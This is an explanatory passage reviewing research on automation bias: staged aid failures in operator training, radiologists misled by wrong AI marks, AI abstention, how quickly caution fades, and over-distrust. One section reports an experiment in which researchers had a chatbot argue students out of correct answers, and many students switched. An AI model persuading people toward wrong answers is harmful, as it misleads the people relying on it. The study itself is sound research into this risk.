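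On one test flight, the motor that moves the ailerons (the flaps that roll the aircraft) jammed without warning just after take-off. Pilots who had practised solving problems took a median of 11.9 seconds to start using the relevant autopilot controls, compared with 31.4 seconds for the control group. But they seem to have understood the failure less well, since six of the ten could not name it or its effect afterwards, compared with three of the ten in the control group. The difference in reaction time was the only significant timing difference on any single flight, and with several measures on each of six flights, one such result could easily arise by chance.

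The time to a first response is also an uncertain measure of when a pilot noticed a failure. Everyone had practised handling a failure of the computer that supplies airspeed and altitude, and the instruments displayed a warning when it failed. The control group took a median of 23.8 seconds to respond, but the problem-solving group took 76.3, presumably because its pilots had seen the warning and were thinking about what to do. A pilot who notices a silent failure may also stop to think, so a slow response does not necessarily mean that the pilot was not looking.

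### Taking back control of a car

Driving research has mostly studied failures that come with a warning. Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot manage, then alert the driver to take over, usually with a sound and a message. Because this takeover request alerts the driver to the problem, the driver's response depends mainly on how well they handle it.

In a driving simulator, familiarising people with takeover requests beforehand improved their first takeover more than a later one. Some drivers read or heard a description of a request, some experienced one, and some did both. The pattern resembles the Berlin study of misses, in which the untrained group caught up after one miss during the test. But the drivers may have needed only one attempt to learn how to take the wheel quickly, and could have improved without watching the road more closely while the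 car was driving.

Drivers without familiarisation also trusted the automation most, both before and after using it. *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2015) reports another experiment, with 80 German and Chinese drivers, in which takeover requests lowered trust only temporarily. By the end, the drivers trusted the system more than they had at the start. Their trust ratings were not connected to the measures of their behaviour.

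Takeover requests may even teach drivers the opposite of what failure exposure is meant to teach. A driver who has received several requests, each in good time, has learned that the car will issue one whenever the driver must take over. This belief leads to an omission error when the car fails without warning. To test for complacency, researchers would have to let the car drift out of its lane without alerting the driver, and record where the driver had been looking in the minutes before.

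## Earlier errors and later reliance on AI advice

Lessons from the simulated spacecraft may not carry over to AI advisers, meaning systems that recommend an answer or a decision to a person who makes the final choice. An operator who doubts AFIRA's diagnosis can verify it in seconds by checking the nitrogen flow gauge. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram has no equally quick check, and neither does someone who asks a chatbot about a pension.

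### What a person can check

Most AI advice has no equivalent of AutoCAMS's short list of necessary readings. To check an AI's conclusion that a mammogram is clear, a radiologist has to search the whole image, which is the job the AI should make easier. A complete check can take as much effort as working without the AI. Without a list of readings, researchers also cannot easily calculate a verification score. Most experiments with AI advisers record only whether people use the AI or accept its answer.

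Wrong advice from a chatbot may also be more convincing than a wrong line on a display, because the chatbot can argue for it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had a chatbot try to talk students out of a correct answer they felt sure of. After a conversation, 42 per cent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a one-line message naming it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays changed how often people followed an AI's advice but did not make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

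Feedback is also slower in medical imaging than in AutoCAMS, where operators discover a wrong repair almost at once. It can take years for a reader to find out that an AI missed a tumour, and by then they have seen thousands of other images.

### Wrong AI prompts in mammography

Mammography provides some of the clearest evidence that experienced professionals follow wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting what a mammogram shows. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, and this happened at every level of expertise, according to RSNA (2023), the radiological society that published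 the study.

The ten correct suggestions resemble the faultless practice that the information group received in Berlin. But every radiologist got the same ten, so the experiment cannot show whether an early error would have protected them from later complacency, or even whether the correct suggestions made them more trusting.

In a more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The AI was a commercial product that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100, showing only those that score 10 or more. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

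On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. These misses are omission errors, like those the Berlin students made when AFIRA gave no alert. The readers' eyes also settled on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. This drop was small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the tumour without registering it.

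The AI's false marks did not cause the same harm. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent to 39 per cent. Readers may take a mark with a low score as reassurance as much as a warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something in this case without the AI, but only two did with it.

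This pilot study had ten readers, all of whom read the cases without AI first, so session order could explain part of the change. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate. Still, it is striking that so many errors did not make the readers more cautious. Neither account mentions any feedback to the readers, and a lack of it may explain why.

General AI training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which every doctor had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial gave 44 doctors six invented cases and let them consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors for the other, which did significantly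 worse. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped, and none of the doctors practised with errors. Structured training on the common ways AI fails would be closer to failure exposure, and mammography researchers have suggested it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

### Watching an AI make one, three or five errors

To test how earlier errors affect reliance, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied them in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a study of 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

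Participants first watched ten demonstrations. Each showed a sketch of a diagram and an imaginary user's instructions for it, and participants earned ten cents for correctly predicting whether the AI would succeed. The diagrams were chains of three to seven boxes, half with a complication such as a fork. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

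Participants then saw sketches of eight new diagrams and stated how much they would pay for the chance to have the AI draw each one. Each diagram the AI drew successfully would earn them 50 cents. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote instructions for the AI. Because the bid determined whether people bought the chance but not what they paid, they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth. They saw no results until the end, so the results could not change their opinion of the tool while they were bidding.

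For someone who simply wants to maximise their expected earnings, a bid reveals how likely they think success is:

Implied chance of success = bid ÷ reward = $0.27 ÷ $0.50 = 54 per cent

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Success rate people saw | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors led to lower bids, as Anthis and colleagues had predicted. The drops from one error to three (p = 0.009) and from three to five (p = 0.028) were both statistically significant, but the tests were one-sided. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.055 for the second drop. The difference between one error and five is roughly a third of a standard deviation.

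The success rate that people saw fell by 40 percentage points, but the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12. Even people who had watched the tool succeed nine times in ten bid as if it would work about half the time. They may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions, or disliked risking money. They may also have arrived with firm opinions about AI that ten demonstrations could change only slightly.

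Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. The difference was small and not significant (23 cents compared with 25, p = 0.16). Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them, so opinion and behaviour again differed. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

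The demonstrations ran roughly from the simplest diagram to the most complex or the reverse, so the failures clustered at the beginning or the end. The paper reports no separate result for timing. Other research summarised in Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* found that early errors reduced trust in an AI more than late ones did. But in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), timing no longer had a significant effect once users had more control over how they used an algorithm's predictions.

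Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show what difference a first failure makes after faultless practice. The bids also measure whether people want to use the AI, not whether they would notice its mistakes. Someone who bids 27 cents may check every box in the diagram against the sketch, while someone who bids 21 may accept the diagram without checking. Participants also saw a summary of the demonstrations that included the percentage of errors, so the effect on bids could come as much from being told the error rate as from watching the failures.

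### Following an adviser that has been wrong before

A direct test of the remedy would randomly assign people to practise with a faulty or a faultless AI and then give both groups the same wrong advice. A search found no such trial from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, by Jones and colleagues, had no separate practice phase and tested participants only minutes after the earlier errors.

Their participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot's answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer. The instructions warned everyone that the chatbot might be wrong, so the group that saw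 only correct answers resembles the Berlin information group.

The researchers also varied feedback. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

| Experiment | Feedback | Followed the final advice after four right answers | After two right and two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
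| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the third experiment, the final piece of advice was wrong for every student and concerned the question that student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, four earlier errors in the advice cut commission errors from 67 per cent to 21 per cent. This effect was larger than any in the Berlin experiments and came from a bigger sample. Without feedback, the same four errors gave no protection.

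In the second experiment, the students without feedback said that the chatbot with four wrong answers had made mistakes more often than the one with four right answers, but they followed it just as readily. A vague sense that an adviser is unreliable seems too weak to change what people do.

Feedback also made students more likely to follow wrong advice after a faultless record. After four right answers, 67 per cent of the students who knew that the answers were right followed the wrong one, compared with 38 per cent of those who didn't know. Jones and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, but it fits the idea that people learn to stop questioning an aid when its success is confirmed.

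However, an adviser that is wrong four times out of four is unrealistic, and it is easy to handle when there are only two possible answers, because a person can pick the other one. The groups that saw two errors are closer to real life. In the first experiment, among students whose final advice was wrong, 15 of the 21 who had seen two errors followed it, compared with 23 of the 24 who had seen only right answers. The difference is just significant on Fisher's exact test (p = 0.04), but most students in both groups made the error. They had been unsure about these questions, which probably made them easier to persuade. A fourth experiment used questions that people felt sure of, and gave everyone feedback. Among 140 adults with an AI adviser, 55 per cent followed the final advice after two errors, compared with 90 per cent after none. The advice was correct about half the time, so these figures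 include sensible changes of mind as well as commission errors.

Errors without feedback can do harm, because people may learn to repeat the mistake rather than look for it. Vicente et al. (2025) had people classify simulated tissue samples for an invented disease, with advice from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. After the AI was removed, they still misclassified that type more often than people who had never had its help. Vicente and Matute found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that verbal warnings reduced this effect, but a trainer who stages AI errors still has to reveal them.

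Occasional errors may also fail to prepare people for an adviser that gets much worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people got AI advice on 30 chess problems. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent after the 20th problem, by which point it had given them wrong advice on about one problem in five. These people chose a good move 70 per cent of the time just before the change, 21 per cent on the next five problems and 33 per cent on the last five. No group had a faultless AI before the decline, so the earlier errors may still have made the drop smaller than it would otherwise have been.

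### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can also fail to help by giving no advice. Developers are building systems that decline to answer when they would probably be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects people's response to the advice they do get.

In one experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. For each decision, they picked an option, read a message from the AI, and could then change their choice. For 242 of them, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The other 213 got advice on all six. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended everyone a sound option other than the one they had picked. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

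The effect depended on how good people thought they were with money. Among the 115 who rated their own skill highest, 53 per cent accepted the final advice if the AI had sometimes declined to answer, compared with 38 per cent if it had always answered. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes declined, at 68 per cent compared with 73. The difference between these two effects is significant (p = 0.016), but the evidence for each effect alone is weaker. The reported estimates imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the rise among the confident participants, before adjustment for other variables.

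Declined answers seem to have kept confident people willing to accept the AI's corrections. When their first choice was poor, those who got advice every time became less willing to accept correction as the session went on, while those who sometimes got none did not. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the drop to the effort of weighing the AI's opinion against one's own, and confident participants reported less of that effort when the AI sometimes declined to answer. But they estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

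Unlike a wrong answer, a declined answer gives people no evidence that the AI's other answers might be wrong, because, like missing advice from AFIRA, it is obvious and misleads nobody. An AI that declines to answer when it is unsure should also be more reliable when it does answer, so people have good reason to check those answers less. The experiment's instructions encouraged this view by describing an AI that advised only when its input was likely to help, although the researchers chose the declined questions at random.

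Practice with an AI that sometimes declines to answer is therefore a poor substitute for practice with one that is sometimes wrong. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting it was never a commission error. If declined answers make confident people as receptive to wrong advice as to sound advice, such practice would make them more likely to commit such errors.

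## How many failures are needed and how long the effect lasts

Anyone who builds failures into practice has to decide how many to stage and when to stage more. Most of the experiments with AI advisers tested people within minutes, so they provide little evidence about timing. The process-control experiments cover gaps of up to a week, but none was designed to find the right number of failures.

| Failures before the test | People | Share of practice events | Correct events before the test failure | Time before the test failure | Result |
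|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare false diagnoses | 24 | – | – | – | More checking of diagnoses; effect on errors unclear |
| 2 misses | 23 | 2 of 10 | 9 | About an hour | More looking in quiet periods; 18% overlooked the first test miss, against 80% |
| 1 false diagnosis | 44 | None (it opened the work session) | 5 | 30 minutes | 0% followed the final false diagnosis, against 27% |
| 1 false diagnosis | 44 | None (it opened the work session) | 20 | 2 hours | More checking; 9% followed the final false diagnosis, against 14% |
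| False diagnoses or misses, in separate groups | 45 | – | – | 1 week | Very high automation bias towards false diagnoses after practice with misses |
| A system that was 50% reliable | 40 | About half | – | – | No strong effect on performance or complacency |

A dash marks a figure that the published summaries of the experiment do not give.

One false diagnosis was enough to make people check more for two hours, and two misses were enough to make them look more over the next nine faults. In both cases people almost certainly learned that the aid had been wrong, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair or the experimenter's feedback revealed the miss. Unnoticed failures probably do much less. In the 1993 flight-simulation experiment, for example, repeated failures did not keep busy people from becoming complacent.

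### Whether a second or third failure adds anything

No process-control experiment appears to have varied only the number of practice failures. Comparing the rows of the table cannot isolate the effect of that number, because the rows also differ in the kind of failure, the amount of training and the length of the test.

The study by Bahner and colleagues happens to allow a rough comparison of errors by how many misses participants had already experienced. Every participant experienced two misses during the test, and half had already experienced two in practice.

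| Earlier misses | Overlooked the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 1 | 2 of 9 |
| 2 | 2 of 11 |
| 3 | 2 of 11 |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the first miss. But people who had experienced only one miss had seen it three faults earlier, whereas those who had experienced two had last seen one in practice, at least nine correctly handled faults earlier. One recent miss may work as well as two older ones. Each of the lower rows also contains only two errors, far too few to show whether a second miss halves the remaining risk.

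Experiments with AI advisers suggest that further errors add to the effect. When Jones and colleagues gave students feedback, a second pair of errors in the four conversations reduced agreement with the chatbot's last piece of advice about as much as the first pair did. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids fell as much when errors rose from three to five as when they rose from one to three.

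These results may be consistent with each other if operators learn two things from failures. A single failure shows them that the aid can be wrong, which may be enough to start them checking a few readings. They need to see many more events to learn how often it is wrong, which matters more to someone deciding whether to use the aid at all. This is a guess, since nobody has measured both kinds of learning in one experiment.

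In a practice session of fixed length, adding failures also raises the failure rate, so an experiment that compares two errors with four in four conversations cannot show whether people respond to the number of failures or the rate. Three groups would separate them: one failure in 10 events, four in 40, and four in 10. The first two groups would see the same rate, and the last two would see the same number. The experiment with the half-reliable system is a reason to run this test before adding failures freely, because its trainees had the highest failure rate in the table and showed no strong effect.

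### What ten correct diagnoses prove

Faultless practice would be less of a problem if it gave good evidence that the aid was reliable. A short run gives very little. If an aid fails with the same probability p each time, and one failure does not affect the next, the chance of n correct diagnoses in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the failure rate at which so good a run would happen only one time in 20:

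(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten correct diagnoses:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 1 − 0.741 = 0.259

A trainee who has seen the aid get ten out of ten cases right can't rule out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that it is wrong about a quarter of the time.

| Correct diagnoses in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

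The best guess is lower than the upper bound. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after ten correct diagnoses, estimate a one in 12 chance of a failure next time. A trainee may also know that the manufacturer tested the aid on thousands of cases, which could justify a lower estimate. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that practice faults resemble those at work, and trainers tend to choose clear examples.

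By the time AFIRA missed a fault, the information group in the study of misses had seen it handle 19 faults perfectly, ten in practice and nine in the test. The upper bound on its failure rate was still about 15 per cent, or roughly one fault in seven, yet most of the group overlooked the miss.

People who have seen only a short run of success still seem to expect an aid to fail sometimes. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports a loan-decision experiment with about 280 people. Participants who had received only correct recommendations rated the adviser's reliability at about 86 per cent, hardly different from the 83 per cent given by those who had experienced a failure. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid's reliability.

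Seeing the failure did make people's loan decisions depart 50 per cent further from the recommendation than those of people who had seen no failure, but it explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in these departures. So a staged failure probably does not work mainly by correcting an inflated estimate.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates depend on how much of an aid's work they have seen and how conspicuous its errors are. It distinguishes sensitivity from calibration. Estimates are sensitive if they rise and fall with the aid's real reliability, and calibrated if they match it. They can be one without the other. Strickland et al. (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an aid whose reliability changed without warning. After each ship, the students learned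 whether the aid had been right, then estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but lagged behind the changes and never quite reached the new reliability.

### Correct advice, elapsed time and a changed aid

The protective effect of experiencing failures may fade for several reasons. A run of correct advice may weaken it, because people who skip checks save effort without making errors. People may also forget the failures over time. Or the aid may change, so that what people learned about its failures no longer applies.

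Laboratory sessions do not separate the effect of repeated correct advice from the effect of time. In the experiment with an early failure, five correct diagnoses took half an hour and 20 took two hours. In a plant with one alarm a week, 20 would take almost five months. If only the number of correct diagnoses matters, an effect that lasted the two hours should also last the five months, but if people forget as time passes, it could be gone before the third alarm.

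Only one experiment in the table tested trainees after a break from the aid, a week after practice. Its results suggest that the kind of failure they had practised with still mattered, so at least some of what they learned lasted a week. The experiment had no group tested on the same day as practice, so we can't tell how much of the learning had faded.

Earlier practice may not protect operators after the aid changes, even if they remember it perfectly. For example, a software update could stop an aid from naming the wrong cause but make it miss more faults. Operators who had practised only with false diagnoses would then double-check the aid's diagnoses but might not look for faults it had missed.

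People may also be unlikely to notice the change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75 or 90 per cent reliability and then, without warning, lost 0, 5 or 10 per cent of it. Such losses are hard to spot over a small number of decisions. If an aid drops from 90 to 80 per cent, the expected number of errors in 20 decisions rises from two to four, but an unchanged aid would make four or more errors about 13 per cent of the time. Over 100 decisions, the expected number rises from ten to 20, and an unchanged aid would make 20 or more errors only about one time in 500. These comparisons assume that the operator finds out about every error.

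### How the effect could fade

A simple model shows what fading over a run of correct advice might look like. Its numbers are invented. Imagine that a failure makes people more careful, and that each correct event afterwards removes 10.9 per cent of whatever extra care remains:

Effect left after n correct events = (1 − 0.109)ⁿ = 0.891ⁿ

After five correct events 56 per cent of the effect is left, and after 20 only 10 per cent.

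This model closely fits the commission errors in the early-failure experiment, but mostly by luck. Students with an early failure had a 27-point advantage after five correct diagnoses. Under the model, that advantage would shrink to about five points after 20 correct diagnoses. The observed advantage was 4.5 points, which is a difference of one student out of 22.

The checking data are evidence against such rapid fading. Over the 20 correct diagnoses, Reichenbach and colleagues found an average gap of 5.4 points between students with and without an early failure, with no significant change from block to block. To average 5.4 points while fading as fast as in the model, the gap would have had to start at about 13 points. But it could not have exceeded eight points if the comparison group was opening 92 per cent from the start.

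Even so, rapid fading is not completely ruled out. The true average gap may be much smaller than 5.4 points, in which case it could have started below eight. The ceiling could also hide a decline, because a slightly wary student and a very wary one may both open every reading and score 100 per cent. Their difference would appear only later, when the less wary student began to skip readings.

Strickland et al. provide some measured rates for comparison. The model that best fitted their data in most conditions uses the delta rule, in which people correct their estimate of the aid's reliability by a fraction of their last mistake:

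New estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Each time the aid is right, the gap between the estimate and 1 shrinks by the fraction α, just as the effect does in the invented model. In the best-fitting version, each person keeps two estimates, one updated slowly and one updated quickly, and uses the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold.

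In one of the conditions, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate 0.35 and the average threshold 0.31. With these values, both estimates are near 100 per cent after a long run of correct advice. A single failure lowers the slow estimate to 97 per cent and the fast one to 65. The 32-point difference is just over the threshold, so the person expects the aid to be right 65 per cent of the time. One correct answer then raises the fast estimate to 77 per cent, the difference falls below the threshold, and the person's expectation returns to 97 per cent.

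In the Berlin experiment, the benefit of a staged failure clearly lasted to the second event, whereas it would have been almost gone by then if checking had followed this estimate. The ship-classifying aid was wrong in 5 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the condition and phase, so one more error was unremarkable, whereas AFIRA's false diagnosis was unexpected. The averages also hide large differences between people. Among participants whose data clearly favoured one model, 7 to 47 per cent, depending on the condition, were best described by a model with no learning.

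Across all the conditions, the average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. If we treat these as rates of fading, an effect would last much longer at the slow rate than at the fast rate.

| Lost with each correct event | Left after 5 | Left after 20 | Left after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest slow rate) | 95% | 82% | 5% |
| 4% (highest slow rate) | 82% | 44% | Under 1% |
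| 10.9% (invented example) | 56% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 44% (highest fast rate) | 6% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

### Habits and the connectionist model

Checking may also depend more on habit than on any estimate of reliability. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of an operator, a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. The model reproduces the decline in monitoring under automation and the effects of varying reliability and of task complexity. It also reproduces the experimental finding that handing control back to the operator from time to time reduces complacency.

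If ordinary learning of this kind produces complacency, operators can become careless without forming any opinion about the aid, because each alarm they accept without checking is practice at not checking. Practice at checking might likewise explain why students who experienced an early failure kept opening every reading while their trust recovered.

That explanation is speculative. The connectionist model accounts for findings about monitoring that researchers already had, which is easier than predicting new ones, and it did not model people checking a diagnosis after an alarm. It also gives no reason to expect a habit of checking to last through a busy month when checking is inconvenient.

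### Why two hours cannot stand in for a year

At the 1 per cent rate in the table above, the gap in checking would shrink by about one percentage point over 20 correct diagnoses. With 22 students in each group, that change would be far too small to detect, and checking would appear stable. Yet after 300 correct diagnoses, only a twentieth of the effect would be left. Stable checking over two hours therefore doesn't show whether the effect would last for years or disappear within a year of daily alarms.

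Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily judge how squeezing months of experience into a few hours affected the strength of their results. The experiment also differed from real work in more than duration. The students were paid volunteers doing an unfamiliar task, with a fault about every six minutes and an experimenter who had just told them to check. An operator in the second year of a job has a backlog, colleagues who skip the check, and no particular reason to think anyone is looking.

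A field study could measure checking without staging failures at work. An employer would randomly assign new operators to practise with or without failures. After a week, a month and six months, it would log which readings they opened before accepting the aid's diagnoses on the job. Errors would be much harder to study. If an aid gives one false diagnosis in 500 and each operator sees 300 diagnoses a year, 100 operators would together see only about 60 false diagnoses a year, spread over different faults and circumstances.

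### A practice schedule

The evidence is good enough to sketch a schedule, provided that trainers know which parts nobody has tested.

| Part of the schedule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Teach people to find faults by hand before they meet the aid | Standard in the Berlin studies of misses and of an early failure, but neither tested leaving it out |
| Include one or two false diagnoses | Tested in small experiments; increases checking and may reduce commission errors |
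| Include one or two misses | Tested with 23 people; reduced omission errors at the next miss |
| Combine false diagnoses and misses in one programme | Inference; Bahner and colleagues recommend it, but their trainees practised only with misses |
| Reveal every failure soon afterwards | Part of the study of misses; compared directly with no feedback only for AI advice |
| Tell trainees how often the real aid fails | Inference |
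| Repeat the failures in refresher sessions | Inference |
| Practise again when the aid changes | Inference |

In the study of misses, practice included ten faults an hour, and the aid missed one in five. At the same pace, a two-hour session could contain 20 faults, of which the aid handles 16 correctly, misses two and misdiagnoses two. The failures should come at unpredictable points, so that trainees cannot learn to be careful only at the end. The one-in-five failure rate is taken from that study for convenience, and the study did not compare it with other rates.

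Trainers should tell trainees that the proportion of failures in practice is artificial. The trainer chose it, so it does not show how often the automation really fails. Even if the failures had not been planned, ten events would be too few to estimate the real rate, because two failures in ten are compatible with any rate from about 3 to 56 per cent.

How often to stage refresher failures is the least certain part, because it depends on how fast the effect fades. If each event the automation handles correctly removes 10.9 per cent of the remaining effect, half is gone after six events, and maintaining it would require so many staged failures that they would fill most of the operators' time. If each event removes 1 per cent, losing half takes 69 events. Since nobody knows the rate, a fixed timetable would be a guess. It may be better to schedule a refresher when checking starts to fall, which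 supervisors can see where software records which readings operators open. Long service is no reason to skip refreshers, because experts become complacent too, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

Refreshers belong in a simulator, where a wrong diagnosis cannot hurt anyone. Between refreshers, operators could occasionally diagnose a fault without the aid. This follows the older finding about handing back control and keeps their manual skills in use. It would not replace a staged false diagnosis, because an operator working without the aid has no wrong advice to resist.

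Records of which readings operators opened will not identify everyone who needs a refresher. In the study of misses, about one in five of the people who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Their records would have looked perfect to a supervisor until the error, so a refresher session should also test whether operators reject a false diagnosis, using a fault they have not seen the aid misdiagnose.

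## Whether failures in practice make people distrust good advice

An aid that fails on one in five faults in practice might fail on only one in 500 at work. After seeing so many staged failures, some trainees may think the aid is less reliable than it is. They could reject correct diagnoses, stop consulting the aid, or spend so long checking it that they would work faster without it. This is over-distrust, which means rejecting, ignoring or checking an aid more than its reliability and the stakes justify.

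Commission errors alone cannot reveal it. Suppose an aid gives 100 diagnoses, of which five are wrong.

| Trainee's habit | Wrong diagnoses followed | Correct diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 5 | 95 of 95 |
| Checks, and usually judges well | 1 of 5 | 2 of 95 |

To measure over-distrust, researchers have to record what people do when the aid is right, including how long they take and how well they keep up with their other tasks. Counting only the wrong diagnoses that people follow would give the best score to a trainee who rejects every diagnosis. Low trust ratings aren't enough to show over-distrust either, because low trust is appropriate for a poor aid.

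### How much trust people lose after an error

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control the process by hand or leave it to three automatic controllers. Faults affected the operators' trust for several trials afterwards. A statistical model based on trust, confidence in one's own manual control and individual bias accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. The abstract gives no sample sizes. If self-confidence matters this much, thorough manual training could make people more willing to abandon an aid after it fails, because they know they can manage without it.

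*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a simulation trial in which a planning tool sometimes produced safe plans that had one aircraft climb in front of another. Controllers did not trust these plans and watched the aircraft closely, expecting them to come too near each other. Mistrust of the tools was one reason the trial did not show the hoped-for increase in traffic capacity. In another project, researchers interviewed four controllers about future automation, and a typical comment was that a tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed".

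Experiments with decision aids have found a similar reaction. *The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err.

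In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recorded people's choices as well as their opinions. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and forecast how well past applicants had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither.

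The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in three further experiments, one of which asked people to choose between the model and another person. Even people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform, and this difference was significant in three of the four experiments.

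The table gives average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, among people who had seen no forecasts and among people who had seen only the forecasts in question.

| Forecasting task | People | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, model or self | 361 | 3.04, falling to 2.49 | 2.70, falling to 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, model or self | 410 | 3.40, falling to 3.34 | 2.85, rising to 2.90 |
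| The same task, repeated | 1,036 | 3.75, falling to 3.34 | 2.92, falling to 2.78 |
| Business students, model or another person | 354 | 3.30, falling to 2.86 | 3.11, falling to 2.79 |

Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. The model's forecasts of the business students missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while placing every student at the 50th percentile would miss by about 25. People who expected a sophisticated model had good reason to be disappointed, but they were wrong to prefer their own forecasts, which missed by almost 27. The loss of confidence was harder to justify in the airline task, which asked people to rank American states by their number of departing passengers. The model's errors were about half the size of people's own, but seeing its forecasts still made people less likely to choose it.

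These studies also differ from failure exposure in two ways. They compared people who had seen a model's errors with people who had seen nothing, whereas the Berlin group's comparison trainees had seen the automation succeed repeatedly. Their participants also had to choose one forecaster to determine their whole bonus and could not check a forecast before accepting it.

### Which errors put people off most

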